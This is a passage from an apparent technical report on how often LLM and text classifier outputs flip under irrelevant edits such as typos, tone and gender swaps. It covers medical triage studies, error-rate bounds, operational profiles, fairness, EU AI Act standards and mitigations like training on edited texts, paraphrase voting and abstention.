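balanced accuracy = (s + t)/2

About 85 per cent of the cases have the more common answer, which is presumably that the patient needs a visit. Setting π to 0.85 and solving for s and t gives these estimates for the unedited cases, in per cent:

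| | Needed a visit but didn't get the recommendation | Got the recommendation without needing a visit |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 5 | 10 |
| GPT-4o | 3 | 6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2 | 61 |

Llama and GPT-4o differed by only 7 points in accuracy on this question, but Llama would have sent about ten times as many patients to a clinician unnecessarily. Before the edits, GPT-4o apparently would have sent no more patients unnecessarily than the physicians, so the finding about most models doesn't apply to it on this question.

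An edit can push models towards recommending too much care or too little. In one message, a patient with stomach pain suspected a spicy lunch. The physicians thought that no tests were needed, and so did all five models. When the patient sounded less certain, all five models recommended tests, but most physicians still thought none were needed. Another patient had had difficulty and pain when swallowing for a week. The edited message mentioned "some difficulty swallowing" and asked whether this was "likely" a side effect. Most physicians wanted a visit and further tests for both versions, but four of the five models no longer recommended either after the edit.

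In the same study, MedGemma was 8.5 points less accurate for women than for men on whether a visit was needed. Most of this gap seems to come from differences between the cases other than gender. After the researchers swapped the genders, the model was still 5.5 points less accurate on the cases that had originally described women and now described men. If words such as "she" had caused the gap, the swap should have reversed it.

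### Typos, spaces and tone in patients' messages

*The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by an overlapping team, tested more kinds of edit but did not have clinicians read the edited texts. The team used 61 messages from cancer patients and 147 Reddit posts, and asked the same three questions about treatment to GPT-4, two Llama 3 models and Palmyra-Med, a medical model. Each model wrote a full reply, and the smaller Llama model extracted the three yes-or-no answers from it.

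The researchers ran every text three times with some randomness and subtracted the changes between runs on the unedited text. The table shows the remaining rates in percentage points, averaged over the four models. The last two columns concern the question about managing at home. "Reduced care" means the model switched to telling the patient to stay at home, and the last column covers cases where this was wrong according to clinicians' answers.

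| Edit | Changed: home | Changed: visit | Changed: resource | Reduced care | Wrongly reduced care |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 1.7 | 2.7 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| Gender removed | 7.4 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| Uncertain tone | 9.8 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Colourful tone | 12.9 | 5.4 | 6.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Full stops to exclamation marks | 6.8 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| Typos | 7.0 | 3.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
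| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 3.6 | 2.9 |

The typos altered 3 per cent of characters, and the extra spaces appeared at 1.5 per cent of positions. Even these edits changed the advice about managing at home in 6 or 7 per cent more cases than repeated runs did. Colourful tone had the largest effect on all three questions. The tone was stronger than in the 2026 study, with additions such as "Oh god" at the start of a message about a rash.

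Counting both directions together, changes in the recommendations rose by 7 to 9 per cent after the edits. MIT News, in *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments*, reported this range as the rise in suggestions to manage at home. Changes towards managing at home rose by between 1 and 7 points, depending on the edit, and the increase for typos was not statistically significant. If the two rates have the same denominator, about half of the additional changes were towards more care, which would fit the finding that overall accuracy did not change.

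The researchers say they aimed to show that answers change, not that a given edit reliably shifts them in one direction. But wrongly reduced care matters even if wrongly increased care cancels it out in the average. Abinitha Gourabathina told MIT News that failing to recommend a needed visit is much more harmful than recommending an unneeded one. The study also found about 7 per cent more errors for women than for men after spaces were added.

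A further experiment at temperature zero was meant to remove the randomness, but its results are hard to use because the paper's text and table conflict. The text of *The Medium is the Message* assumes that nothing changes without an edit and reports changes in 24 per cent of cases. The table lists 24 per cent as the rate without an edit, and the rates for most of the edited versions are within a few points of that.

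The team also tested models that wrote diagnoses in free text, using 1,333 cases. Accuracy fell by 5 to 9 points after every kind of edit, whether the model read a case description or held a conversation with a simulated patient. The fall was about as large for lower-case text as for swapped gender. Clinicians had supplied the correct diagnoses, but no clinician tried to diagnose the edited cases.

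### Medical students and rewritten cases

In *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) had 36 medical students, not physicians, read the edited texts. For each of 800 texts, three students and four models answered the same three questions. The study concludes that edits to gender and tone affected the models more than the students.

This conclusion depends on an unsuitable measure. The study uses mutual information, which expresses how much an answer to the original text reveals about the answer to the edited text:

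MI = Σ P(a, b) log₂ [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))]

The study treats higher mutual information between a and b, the answers before and after the edit, as a sign of greater stability. But a model that always answers "yes" has a mutual information of zero, even though its answer never changes.

The problem remains if the model gives the same answer in nearly every case. Suppose a model answers "yes" to 98 per cent of cases and never flips. Its mutual information is 0.14 bits. A student who answers "yes" to 60 per cent of both versions and flips on 15 per cent of cases scores 0.37 bits, so the measure ranks the student as more stable. According to the study, the models almost never recommended managing at home and almost always recommended tests or other resources. Their low scores could therefore come from giving the same answer to nearly everyone.

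*The MedPerturb Dataset* reports that the students changed their recommendations about 20 per cent more than the models did when a case's format changed. To create the new formats, GPT-4 played both doctor and patient in a conversation based on each case, then summarised what the patient had said. The students also recommended managing at home over 30 per cent more often after reading a summary than after reading the original.

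The students may have been right to answer differently. The simulated patient answered only the questions the simulated doctor asked, so a summary could lack important facts from the original case. Different students also read each version, and they often disagreed even on the same text. The flip rates can't separate the effects of lost information, disagreement between students, and the models' tendency to give the same answer to most patients.

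### Conversations in emergency triage

*LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (Srirag, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found a large gap in accuracy between newer models and clinicians, but it doesn't compare the stability of the two under edits. Six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, read conversations between a nurse and a patient and assigned one of five levels of urgency. The main measure was weighted kappa, which penalises large errors more than small ones. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement with the correct levels, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

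Each model judged the conversation at five points, starting with the first four turns, in which the patient gives the main complaint. Seeing more of the conversation improved the models' scores little or not at all. They scored between 0.59 and 0.70 on complete written records, and lower on conversations based on the same records.

The researchers then edited the conversations in six ways. Four of the edits delete part of the conversation, so a change of label is not a violation, because the model has less information. The other two only change the order, but the model has the same information as before only once it has read the whole conversation. At that point, every model returned to its usual score if the main complaint had been moved to the end. Shuffling pairs of turns still changed every model's score, but it can also make a conversation hard to follow, so a clinician might change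 the label too.

In a separate test on 50 unedited conversations, three clinicians could choose when to decide. They scored between 0.89 and 0.94, whereas the best model scored 0.30. The clinicians also tended to wait for more information before deciding. Srirag and colleagues report no results for clinicians on the shuffled versions, so the test doesn't show whether clinicians would have been more stable than the models.

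### Other professions

These comparisons all concern medicine and can't be applied directly to hiring, law, benefits claims or security incidents. Professionals differ in how consistent they are, and an edit that is irrelevant in one job may matter in another. A recruiter might reasonably treat typos in an application as a sign of carelessness, but typos in a patient's description of chest pain are little help in judging whether the pain is dangerous.

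A fair comparison in any of these fields would need three groups of professionals, two reading the original texts and one reading the edited texts. Disagreement between the first two groups would show how much answers vary without any edit. If the third group disagreed with the first no more often than the second group did, there would be little evidence that the edit affected the professionals. Researchers could then test the classifier on the same texts, with repeated runs as its baseline, and compare how many flips the edit added for the classifier and for the professionals.

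## What does a violation rate say about reliability in use?

A violation rate sets a minimum for a classifier's error rate if the edits left the right labels unchanged. If 10 per cent of pairs violate an invariance relation, at least 5 per cent of the outputs are wrong. The rate sets no maximum, so a classifier with no violations can still be wrong every time. How often wording affects decisions in practice also depends on how often people write in the ways the tester tried.

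### The minimum error rate

Each valid violation of an invariance relation on labels involves at least one wrong output. If V of N pairs are valid violations, the 2N outputs therefore contain at least V errors, and

mean error rate over source and follow-up inputs ≥ V/2N = v/2

where v is the valid violation rate. With only two labels, the relationship is exact:

mean error rate = v/2 + u

where u is the share of pairs in which the classifier makes the same mistake on both texts, which testing for violations can't reveal.

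This result holds even when a model's output varies randomly between runs. If a model labels the same message "urgent" once and "routine" once, one of those labels is wrong, whatever caused the change. A tester who only wants the minimum error rate therefore shouldn't subtract the repeated-run baseline, but should still remove false alarms first, because they involve no error. The result also depends on each text having a single right label. If competent physicians could reasonably call a message either urgent or routine, a flip between the two doesn't show that the model made a mistake.

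The true error rate is often much higher than the minimum implied by the violation rate. In Cho and colleagues' inference tests, the violation rate was 17 per cent, which means an error rate of at least 8.5 per cent if every violation was real. The models got about 29 per cent of the source texts wrong.

The minimum applies to the average over both sets of texts, and all the errors could be in one of them. Some papers report the error rate on the original texts, eₛ, and the flip rate, but not the error rate on the edited texts, e_f. A reader can then narrow it down:

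|v − eₛ| ≤ e_f ≤ v + eₛ

With 3 per cent errors on the original texts and 10 per cent valid flips, the error rate on the edited texts must be between 7 and 13 per cent. The output can have changed from wrong to right on at most 3 per cent of the texts, so it changed from right to wrong on at least 7 per cent.

If several versions of a text have the same correct label, the number of correct outputs can't exceed the number of versions that got the most common output. If a classifier labels 8 of 11 versions "urgent" and 3 "routine", at least 3 of the 11 outputs are wrong.

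### How often each kind of input occurs

The operational profile of a system is how often each kind of input and variation occurs when the system is in use. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, use it to define the error rate in use. If p(x) is the probability that the next input is x, then

error rate in use = Σ p(x) · I(x)

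where I(x) is 1 if the classifier gets x wrong and 0 otherwise.

The same weighting works for flips. If kind i makes up a share pᵢ of all messages and has a flip rate of vᵢ, then

share of decisions that depend on wording = Σ pᵢvᵢ

The table works this out for an invented triage service.

| Kind of message | Share of messages | Flip rate | Share of all decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| With typos | 30% | 2% | 0.6% |
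| With an unusual tone | 10% | 5% | 0.5% |
| Plainly written | 60% | – | 0 |
| All | 100% | – | 1.1% |

If the service receives 10,000 messages a day, about 110 would have got a different label had the patient written the same thing plainly.

This calculation assumes that no message has both typos and an unusual tone, and that the tester's edits resemble what patients write. It also assumes that the flip rates hold for the patients who write this way, which may not be true, because people who type carelessly may also write shorter messages or be more seriously ill. The flip rates must also exclude false alarms and changes that would have happened if the same message had been run twice.

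Each of the 110 decisions involves a message that a patient sent and a plainer version that nobody sent. The wrong label may belong to the plainer version, so anywhere from 0 to 110 of the patients could have received a wrong label.

The estimate also has a sampling error. Zhao and colleagues combine the uncertainty about how common an input is with the uncertainty about how often the classifier fails on it. For independent estimates of p and v,

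Var(pv) = p²Var(v) + v²Var(p) + Var(p)Var(v)

If the tester measured each flip rate on 500 pairs and knew the shares exactly, the 95 per cent interval would run from about 70 to 150 decisions a day. If the shares came from reading only 200 messages, the interval would widen to about 60 to 160. In this example, measuring the flip rates more precisely would narrow the interval more than reading more messages would.

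A different profile can change the result considerably. If 5 per cent of messages had typos and 50 per cent had an unusual tone, the same classifier would make 260 decisions a day that depended on wording. A simple average of the two flip rates, 3.5 per cent, would be wrong for both services because it ignores how often each kind of message occurs.

The profile is hard to determine. Zhao and colleagues note that developers normally collect balanced training data, with similar numbers of examples for every label, so the data don't show how common each kind of input is in use. Their method divides all possible inputs into small cells and assumes that everything in a cell has the same right label. That assumption is reasonable for pictures, because real pictures with different labels tend to be far apart, but it would often fail for text, where adding "not" changes a message very little and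 can reverse its label.

A tester can avoid the weighting by starting from real messages. People rewrite a random sample in plain, correctly spelled language without changing the content, and the tester counts how many labels change. Messages that are already plain stay as they are and count as unflipped pairs. The flip rate in this sample estimates the 1.1 per cent directly and includes messages with several peculiarities at once. The disadvantage is the amount of work, since even a sample of 2,000 messages with 22 flips would give an interval from 0.7 to 1.7 per cent.

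The profile also helps testers decide which failures to look for. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning*, argue that testers who ignore it are likely to spend their budget on failures that users rarely or never encounter. They propose searching for failures that are relatively likely to occur in use. This is sensible for accidental variation, but a spammer will choose inputs that work, even if they were rare before.

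### The cost of each error

Two classifiers with the same flip rate can do different amounts of harm. Suppose a triage service considers one missed urgent case as bad as 20 unnecessary appointments, and two classifiers each give 100 patients a wrong label because of wording. One misses 50 urgent cases and causes 50 unnecessary appointments, which is as bad as 50 × 20 + 50 = 1,050 unnecessary appointments. The other misses 10 urgent cases and causes 90 unnecessary appointments, which is as bad as 10 × 20 + 90 = 290.

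A tester can count flips from "urgent" to "routine" without knowing the right labels, but some of these flips may correct a mistake. To find out how many were harmful, someone has to read the messages whose labels flipped, which is usually feasible because there are few of them.

### Review by a person

Many classifiers only advise a human reviewer, who makes the final decision. This review reduces the harm from a wrong label only if the reviewer notices the error. A flip is hard to notice because the reviewer sees only one version of the message and can't tell that the label would be different without a typo.

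If w decisions have a wrong label and the reviewer corrects a share r of them, (1 − r)w errors remain. Suppose 60 of the 110 decisions in the triage example are wrong. A reviewer who corrects 70 per cent leaves 18 errors a day, while one who corrects 10 per cent leaves 54. Reviewers often accept a machine's wrong advice when they would have decided correctly on their own (automation bias), so an operator can't assume that r is high just because the reviewers are experts. The operator can measure r by mixing some deliberately mislabelled messages into the reviewers' work and counting how many they correct. In triage, this has to be done in an exercise, not with waiting patients.

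The value of r also depends on which outputs the reviewer sees. If moderators check only the posts that a classifier has marked as harmful, they can restore a harmless post that was blocked because of a typo. They never see a threat that the classifier passed because of a misspelling, so r is zero for errors in that direction.

### Writers whose messages flip more often

An average flip rate can hide large differences between people. Suppose that all the messages with an unusual tone in the triage example come from the same tenth of patients. The flip rate for these patients is 5 per cent, and for everyone else it is about 0.7 per cent. If flips are independent, a patient in the first group has a 64 per cent chance of at least one decision that depended on wording over 20 messages, compared with 13 per cent for other patients.

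People who write in a second language are an obvious group to worry about, but there is little good evidence on them. *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used software to imitate how people with eight different first languages write English at a basic level. The software made changes such as leaving out articles, changing the word order and simplifying the grammar. The researchers also added typos, both alone and with the second-language style, and tested four models on six sets of tasks. None of the tasks is text classification in the sense used here, though two are multiple choice.

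The table shows percentage accuracy on school mathematics problems. The columns for second-language style are averages over the eight first languages, calculated from the published results.

| Model | Original | Second-language style | Heavy typos | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 96.8 | 77.2 | 91.0 | 70.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 95.5 | 75.4 | 88.9 | 67.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 87.2 | 65.7 | 68.1 | 47.3 |
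| Llama 3 8B | 76.9 | 57.5 | 58.1 | 40.8 |

All four models lost between 19 and 22 points, with GPT-5.2 losing about 20, although they differ greatly in ability. Heavy typos, by contrast, lowered the two weaker models' scores about three times as much as the two stronger models' scores. A likely explanation for the similar losses is that the software damaged about a fifth of the problems so badly that no model could solve them. If so, the results are less alarming for second-language writers than they first appear.

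Liu and colleagues had members of their team compare 360 of the rewritten texts with the originals. Only 60 to 73 per cent kept both the meaning and the key information, depending on the first language. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the share was about as low for texts with heavy typos, at 63 per cent, and GPT-5.2 performed fairly well on those.

The differences between first languages are also hard to interpret. GPT-5.2 lost 9 points when the software imitated French speakers and 25 when it imitated Arabic speakers. The software follows different rules for each language, so the gap doesn't show that the model works better for French speakers. Liu and colleagues state that their study does not establish discrimination against second-language writers or harm in deployment.

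The study is more informative about combinations. Liu and colleagues compare the loss from both changes together with the sum of the separate losses:

δ = (loss from style + loss from typos) − loss from both

On the mathematics problems, δ was close to zero on average, so the combined loss was roughly the sum of the separate losses. On multiple-choice questions about general knowledge, Llama lost 11 points less from the combination than the sum predicts. In some tasks with free-text answers, the combination did slightly more damage than the sum predicts. A tester who has measured typos and tone separately therefore can't be sure what happens to messages with both, and should test some of those too.

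To test whether a classifier is less stable for second-language writers, a tester would need real messages from both first- and second-language writers, used with their consent. Editors would rewrite each message in plain language, and the tester would compare how often the classifier's output flipped in each group, and in which direction.

### Are unstable outputs unfair?

A widely accepted principle of justice is that like cases should be treated alike. Suppose two people in identical circumstances apply for the same benefit. One writes "I can't work since my accident", the other writes "i cant work since my acident", and a classifier recommends approval only for the first. Spelling is not relevant under the rules and is no reason to refuse a benefit, so the second applicant seems to have a legitimate complaint. Even if the classifier is right 98 per cent of the time, that doesn't answer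 the complaint, because the figure describes how the classifier treats other people.

One objection is that every error treats like cases differently. A classifier that approves one eligible applicant and refuses another does this even if their texts have nothing in common. On this view, flips are unfair only because they involve errors, which the error rate already covers. This seems mostly right, but the cause of an error can matter too. The agency can point to a relevant explanation for a refusal if the applicant left out an important date, but not if the cause was a missing apostrophe. Someone who leaves out apostrophes will probably do so again, so the errors may also fall repeatedly on the same people.

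Another reply is that human decisions vary too. In tests by Gourabathina and colleagues, even physicians' majority answers changed for many of the edited cases, at least partly because different physicians read them. If officials are less consistent than a classifier, using the classifier should reduce unequal treatment. This is a good argument against demanding a flip rate of zero.

The inconsistency of human officials is a weaker defence of an unstable classifier when one classifier replaces many officials. Officials have different quirks, so an applicant whom one refuses may succeed with another. A single classifier applies the same quirks in every office, and asking it again usually gives the same answer. But an agency can test a classifier on thousands of pairs of slightly different wordings before using it, which it could hardly do with its staff. Instability alone therefore does not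 show that officials would be fairer. Still, their inconsistency does not excuse flips that fall mainly on one group or that a developer could easily have prevented.

### Legal rules and technical standards

None of the main rules on robustness appears to set a maximum violation rate. The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a general legal requirement. It applies its strictest rules to "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in recruitment and emergency triage. Article 15 of the Act requires these systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. They must also be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise from interaction with people, which would presumably cover typos and unusual phrasing.

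The article contains no number. It leaves measurement to benchmarks and methods whose development the Commission is supposed to encourage. According to an explanatory passage of the Act, reproduced on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 74* page, the appropriate level depends on the system's purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art.

These requirements do not apply yet. Amendments published in July 2026 postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses listed in the Act and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as machinery or medical devices.

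The standards matter because the Act presumes that a system conforming to an official European standard meets the corresponding requirement. The Commission requested these standards in 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published only one, on quality management. The standard on robustness is at an early stage. *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page of the German standards institute DIN, gives 4 August 2026 as the start of work on that part.

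International standards bodies have published more, but mainly about how to test. ISO/IEC's *Software and systems engineering* (2020), a technical report that offers guidance but sets no requirements, has sections on metamorphic testing and on acceptance criteria, the conditions a system must meet to pass. A newer specification, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), does contain requirements. Testers following it identify a system's risks and choose tests to suit them. This approach fits poorly with a single limit for all systems, and the published summary contains no such limit.

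Other standards could eventually be more specific. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government list from July 2026, lists a published series on the robustness of neural networks. One part covers mathematical proofs of robustness, according to CEN/CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI)*, but these proofs remain impractical for large language models. The list also includes standards for evaluating language processing and measuring classifier performance, both still in development.

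With no official limit, some people may be tempted to use their testing software's default, which in Giskard allows flips in almost half of all pairs.

An operator can instead set a limit based on how much harm it will accept. Suppose the triage service decides that typos may change at most 20 of its 10,000 daily decisions. Since 3,000 messages a day contain typos, the flip rate for typos must not exceed 20/3,000, or about 0.7 per cent. To show this with 95 per cent confidence, the operator would need to test about 450 independent pairs and find no flips, or test more pairs if any flips occurred.

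### What to report with a violation rate

Liu and colleagues argue that people who publish test results have an ethical responsibility to state which conditions they tested, because readers often see only a summary. They treat whether the test covered the inputs in question, whether the edits preserved the task, and whether the scoring was sound as separate questions, and good evidence on one doesn't make up for a lack of evidence on another.

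The table lists seven things a reader needs to interpret a text classifier's violation rate. The example is invented and concerns typos in messages to a triage service.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Edit | One slip onto a neighbouring key per message, never in a number or the name of a medicine |
| Validity check | Two nurses read all the pairs that flipped and 100 that did not, and found no change in the right label |
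| Denominator | 10 flips in 500 pairs, with one edit per message and no replies excluded |
| Repeated-run baseline | 2 flips in 500 between identical runs, for both the original and the edited messages |
| Interval | 1.1 to 3.6 per cent (95 per cent confidence) |
| Direction of flips | 7 from "urgent" to "routine", 3 from "routine" to "urgent" |
| Match to the inputs in use | Source messages drawn at random from last month's; 30 per cent of all messages had typos, most of them a single slip |

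If the classifier serves groups who write differently, the tester should also report the flip rate and its interval for each group. The intervals will be wide for small groups, so finding few or no flips in a small group is weak evidence that the classifier treats its members equally.

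## Can the rate be lowered, and what is lost?

To lower the flip rate, a developer can train the classifier on edited texts, take a vote over several paraphrases, or pass uncertain texts to a person. In the more successful recent tests, training cut flip rates by a third to four fifths. But training can also make a classifier ignore edits that should change the label, and a flip rate measured only on edits that should leave the label unchanged doesn't reveal this loss. Voting multiplies the computation needed, and passing texts to people takes up their time.

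### Training on edited texts

The simplest form of training adds edited copies of the training texts, each with its original label. Another form penalises the classifier whenever its output differs between two versions of a text. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, used such a penalty on MedGemma 4B, which answers yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. Training minimised

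D(p, p′) − log p(y) − log p′(y)

where p and p′ are the model's probabilities for two wordings of a question, y is the right answer, and D measures how far apart p and p′ are. With D alone, the model learned to answer "yes" to every question, which made it perfectly consistent and useless. The other two terms reward right answers and prevented this. After training on 500 pairs of questions, the flip rate fell from 14.6 to 4.4 per cent of 158 test questions, and the model got three fewer questions right. On X-rays from a dataset that training had not used, flips fell from 13.6 to 7.8 per cent.

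*Flip-Flop Consistency* (Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues, 2025) tests a text-only training method that needs no correct labels. The model labels each text under 4 to 15 wordings of the prompt. If more than half of the wordings give the same label, training makes that label more likely under all of them and moves the model's less confident predictions towards its most confident ones. If no label has a majority, the method skips the text.

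After training, the chance that two wordings gave different labels fell from 33 to 22 per cent for Qwen2.5 3B, a small language model, on average over 11 datasets. Performance also rose on average, but not on every dataset. When deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the model flipped less often but scored slightly worse, because the label that most wordings produced had often been wrong before training.

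Much of the gain carried over to new material. When Hejabi and colleagues trained on one dataset and tested on another, agreement between wordings rose in 64 of 80 combinations, by 7.5 points on average. It also rose for prompt wordings left out of training. But the study changed only the prompt around the text and didn't test typos or changed words in the text itself.

Penalties don't always make classifiers more consistent. *Why Agent Caching Fails and How to Fix It* (2026) trained small classifiers to recognise what a user wants, using copies of texts with words swapped, deleted or repeated. With the penalty, consistency went from 89.4 to 89.0 per cent on one dataset, and training took 3.4 times as long. The paper's explanation is that its ordinary training already pulled texts with the same label together, so the penalty had nothing to add. On a second dataset, consistency fell from 66.5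 to 58.8 per cent, but the classifier was right only about a fifth of the time with or without the penalty.

### Voting over paraphrases

Voting leaves the classifier unchanged and works in three steps:

1. A language model writes several paraphrases of the incoming text.
2. The classifier labels each one separately.
3. The software returns the most common label.

Suppose a patient reports trouble breathing, and the classifier labels three paraphrases "urgent", "urgent" and "routine". The vote returns "urgent" and corrects the one mistake. If each label is wrong with probability e and the mistakes are independent, the vote is wrong with probability

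3e²(1 − e) + e³

If a classifier has an error rate of 10 per cent and its mistakes on three paraphrases of a message are independent, a majority vote is wrong 2.8 per cent of the time. But a classifier that has never learned that jaw pain can be a sign of a heart attack would label all three paraphrases of a message about jaw pain "routine", so the vote would also be wrong. If all mistakes are of this kind, the error rate stays at 10 per cent.

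Voting can make a classifier more consistent without making it more accurate. If a share q of a text's paraphrases get the label "urgent", two random paraphrases get different labels with probability 2q(1 − q). Taking the majority label of three random paraphrases replaces q with 3q² − 2q³. For q = 0.9, the flip rate falls from 18 to 5.4 per cent. It falls by the same amount for q = 0.1, but if the right label is "urgent", the error rate rises from 90 to 97 per cent. For q = 0.5, voting changes neither rate. In practice the flip rate will probably fall less than these figures suggest, because paraphrases of one user's message tend to share features that another user's wording lacks.

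*Test-Time Augmentation for LLMs* (Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler, 2026) measured accuracy rather than flips. It tested Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 on 400 items from each of six benchmarks. Voting over paraphrases raised accuracy by 1.8 points on average, compared with 0.9 points for voting over repeated runs of the original text. On film reviews, the only sentiment task, the published standard deviations imply that both methods raised accuracy from 94.5 to 95.5 per cent, a gain of four reviews in 400.

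Voting cost two to six times as much as a single answer, and stronger models gained less from it. On multilingual exam questions, the gain was 2.75 points for Haiku, 2 for the larger Sonnet and 0.25 for Opus, the largest. Haiku with voting still scored below Sonnet without it, so a developer who can afford the larger model should probably try that first.

Results for question answering are less favourable. Faghih and colleagues found that a majority vote over all wordings was more accurate than the original wording in only 8 of 52 combinations of model and dataset. The paraphrases were usually harder for the models than the original questions, which may be why the vote rarely helped. However, six of seven models did better when given their own paraphrases before answering.

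Shared mistakes are common. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026), models approved or rejected items. Repeated answers from the same model had a median error correlation of 1.00, and a vote of three gained almost nothing. Paraphrases should add some variety, but *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) calculates that even at a correlation of 0.3, eight votes are worth only 2.6 independent ones.

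Combining different models doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models answered multiple-choice questions, and the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. The majority answer was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model.

### Passing uncertain texts to a person

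A classifier can also withhold its least certain answers and leave those texts to a person. Since flips concentrate where the margin is narrow, this should remove more flips than withholding answers at random. *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) tested this on questions about chest X-rays. The inputs included images, so the results may not hold for text alone.

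The method calculates the probability p of "yes" and from it the entropy

H = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

which is highest at p = 0.5 and falls to zero as p approaches 0 or 1. The software withholds every answer whose entropy exceeds a threshold. With two possible answers, this is the same as withholding those with the narrowest margins.

The researchers first fine-tuned MedGemma with a penalty for changed answers, as in their earlier study. On 861 questions with about five paraphrases each, the share of questions with at least one flip fell from 74 to 13 per cent, and accuracy rose from 79 to 91 per cent. They then withheld the fine-tuned model's most uncertain 20 per cent of answers. Among the remaining answers, the flip rate fell from 12.1 to 5.7 per cent and the error rate from 8.6 to 3.3 per cent.

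The 12.1 per cent may come from a different setting than the 13 per cent. It matches the rate the study gives after leaving out paraphrases that negate the question or change what it asks.

These figures imply that the withheld fifth contained about 65 of the 104 questions with a flip and 51 of the 74 wrong answers, so nearly 40 questions with a flip still got an automatic answer. Reducing the flip rate to 1.6 per cent meant withholding 79 per cent of the answers. A triage service with 10,000 messages a day would have to pass 2,000 to staff at the first setting and 7,900 at the second.

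The fall from 74 to 13 per cent is probably not typical of what fine-tuning achieves. In the earlier study, the same model without fine-tuning flipped on only 13.6 per cent of 250 questions from the same collection of X-rays. Counting a flip on any of five paraphrases, instead of on just one, could raise that to 68 per cent at most, so the questions or the set-up must have differed too. The results of training also varied. Across five runs that differed only in their random starting point, accuracy on these questions ranged from 52 to 92 per cent. Each trained model therefore needs testing before use, even if the method worked the last time.

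Abstention also leaves some dependence on wording. One patient's message may get an automatic answer while a paraphrase goes to a nurse, who may decide differently. Abstention also doesn't catch errors that the model makes confidently under every wording.

### Labels that stay when they should change

All three methods aim to make the label change less often, but sometimes it should change. A classifier is undersensitive if it keeps its label after an edit that changes the correct label. *Balanced Adversarial Training*, by Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), gives an example in which BERT labelled pairs of questions as equivalent or not. One question asked for the "main difference between digital and analog". When the other was edited to ask for the "sameness" instead of the "difference", BERT still labelled them equivalent, with a probability of 97.6 per cent. In the tests by Karanam and Bhargav,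 DistilBERT likewise kept its label for 71.5 per cent of negated film reviews, although many of the negated sentences made little sense.

Larger language models can also miss small changes of wording that alter the meaning. Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, gave six models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 50 programming problems in which they had swapped a decisive word, such as "max" for "min". They ran the resulting programs on the tests for the original problem, so a program that passed had solved the wrong task. Only 54 per cent of the programs failed these tests, though all of them should have.

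Some of those 54 per cent may have been faulty, since the models also failed 8 to 15 per cent of the unedited problems. But the prompt still contained a function name that described the old task, which made the request contradictory. With a neutral name, about 66 per cent of programs failed the old tests. The result cannot be used to estimate how current classifiers would perform, because the models are well behind those of late 2026 and the task was programming rather than classification, but it is a reason to run such tests on them.

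### Does invariance training make this worse?

The rate can be lowered, and some methods do this without the loss that others cause. Chen, Ji and Evans trained BERT in several ways and then searched for two kinds of failure: synonym substitutions that flip the label, and single antonym substitutions that leave it unchanged. The table shows the percentage of these searches that succeeded.

| Training | Inference: flipped by synonyms | Inference: unchanged by an antonym | Question pairs: flipped by synonyms | Question pairs: unchanged by an antonym |
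|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 36.6 | 57.5 | 21.2 | 44.9 |
| With random synonyms | 10.6 | 63.3 | 4.8 | 50.1 |
| With synonyms that fool the model | 21.7 | 56.5 | 14.7 | 36.3 |
| With synonyms and antonyms | 25.7 | 34.3 | 15.7 | 16.2 |

Training with random synonyms did the most to stop synonyms from flipping BERT's output, but it also made BERT more likely to ignore an antonym. Accuracy on unedited texts hardly changed, so it didn't reveal this problem. Training with synonyms that fool the model helped less but didn't make BERT more likely to ignore antonyms. When the researchers added or removed a "not" instead of using antonyms, training with random synonyms made BERT more likely to ignore the change on question pairs, but not significantly so on inference.

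One possible explanation is that the training used word vectors to find synonyms. Words with opposite meanings often occur in similar sentences and so have similar vectors. A classifier that learns to ignore small differences between vectors may also learn to ignore some that matter.

The antonym rates are probably too high. Swapping in an antonym doesn't always change the right label, and a search for swaps that leave the classifier's output unchanged will tend to find cases where the right label hasn't changed either. The comparison between training methods is more reliable, because all of them were tested with the same kind of search.

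Training on both kinds of edit reduced both kinds of failure, but it lost much of the protection against synonyms. The antonyms in training and testing came from the same source, so the classifier may not have become better at detecting other changes of meaning.

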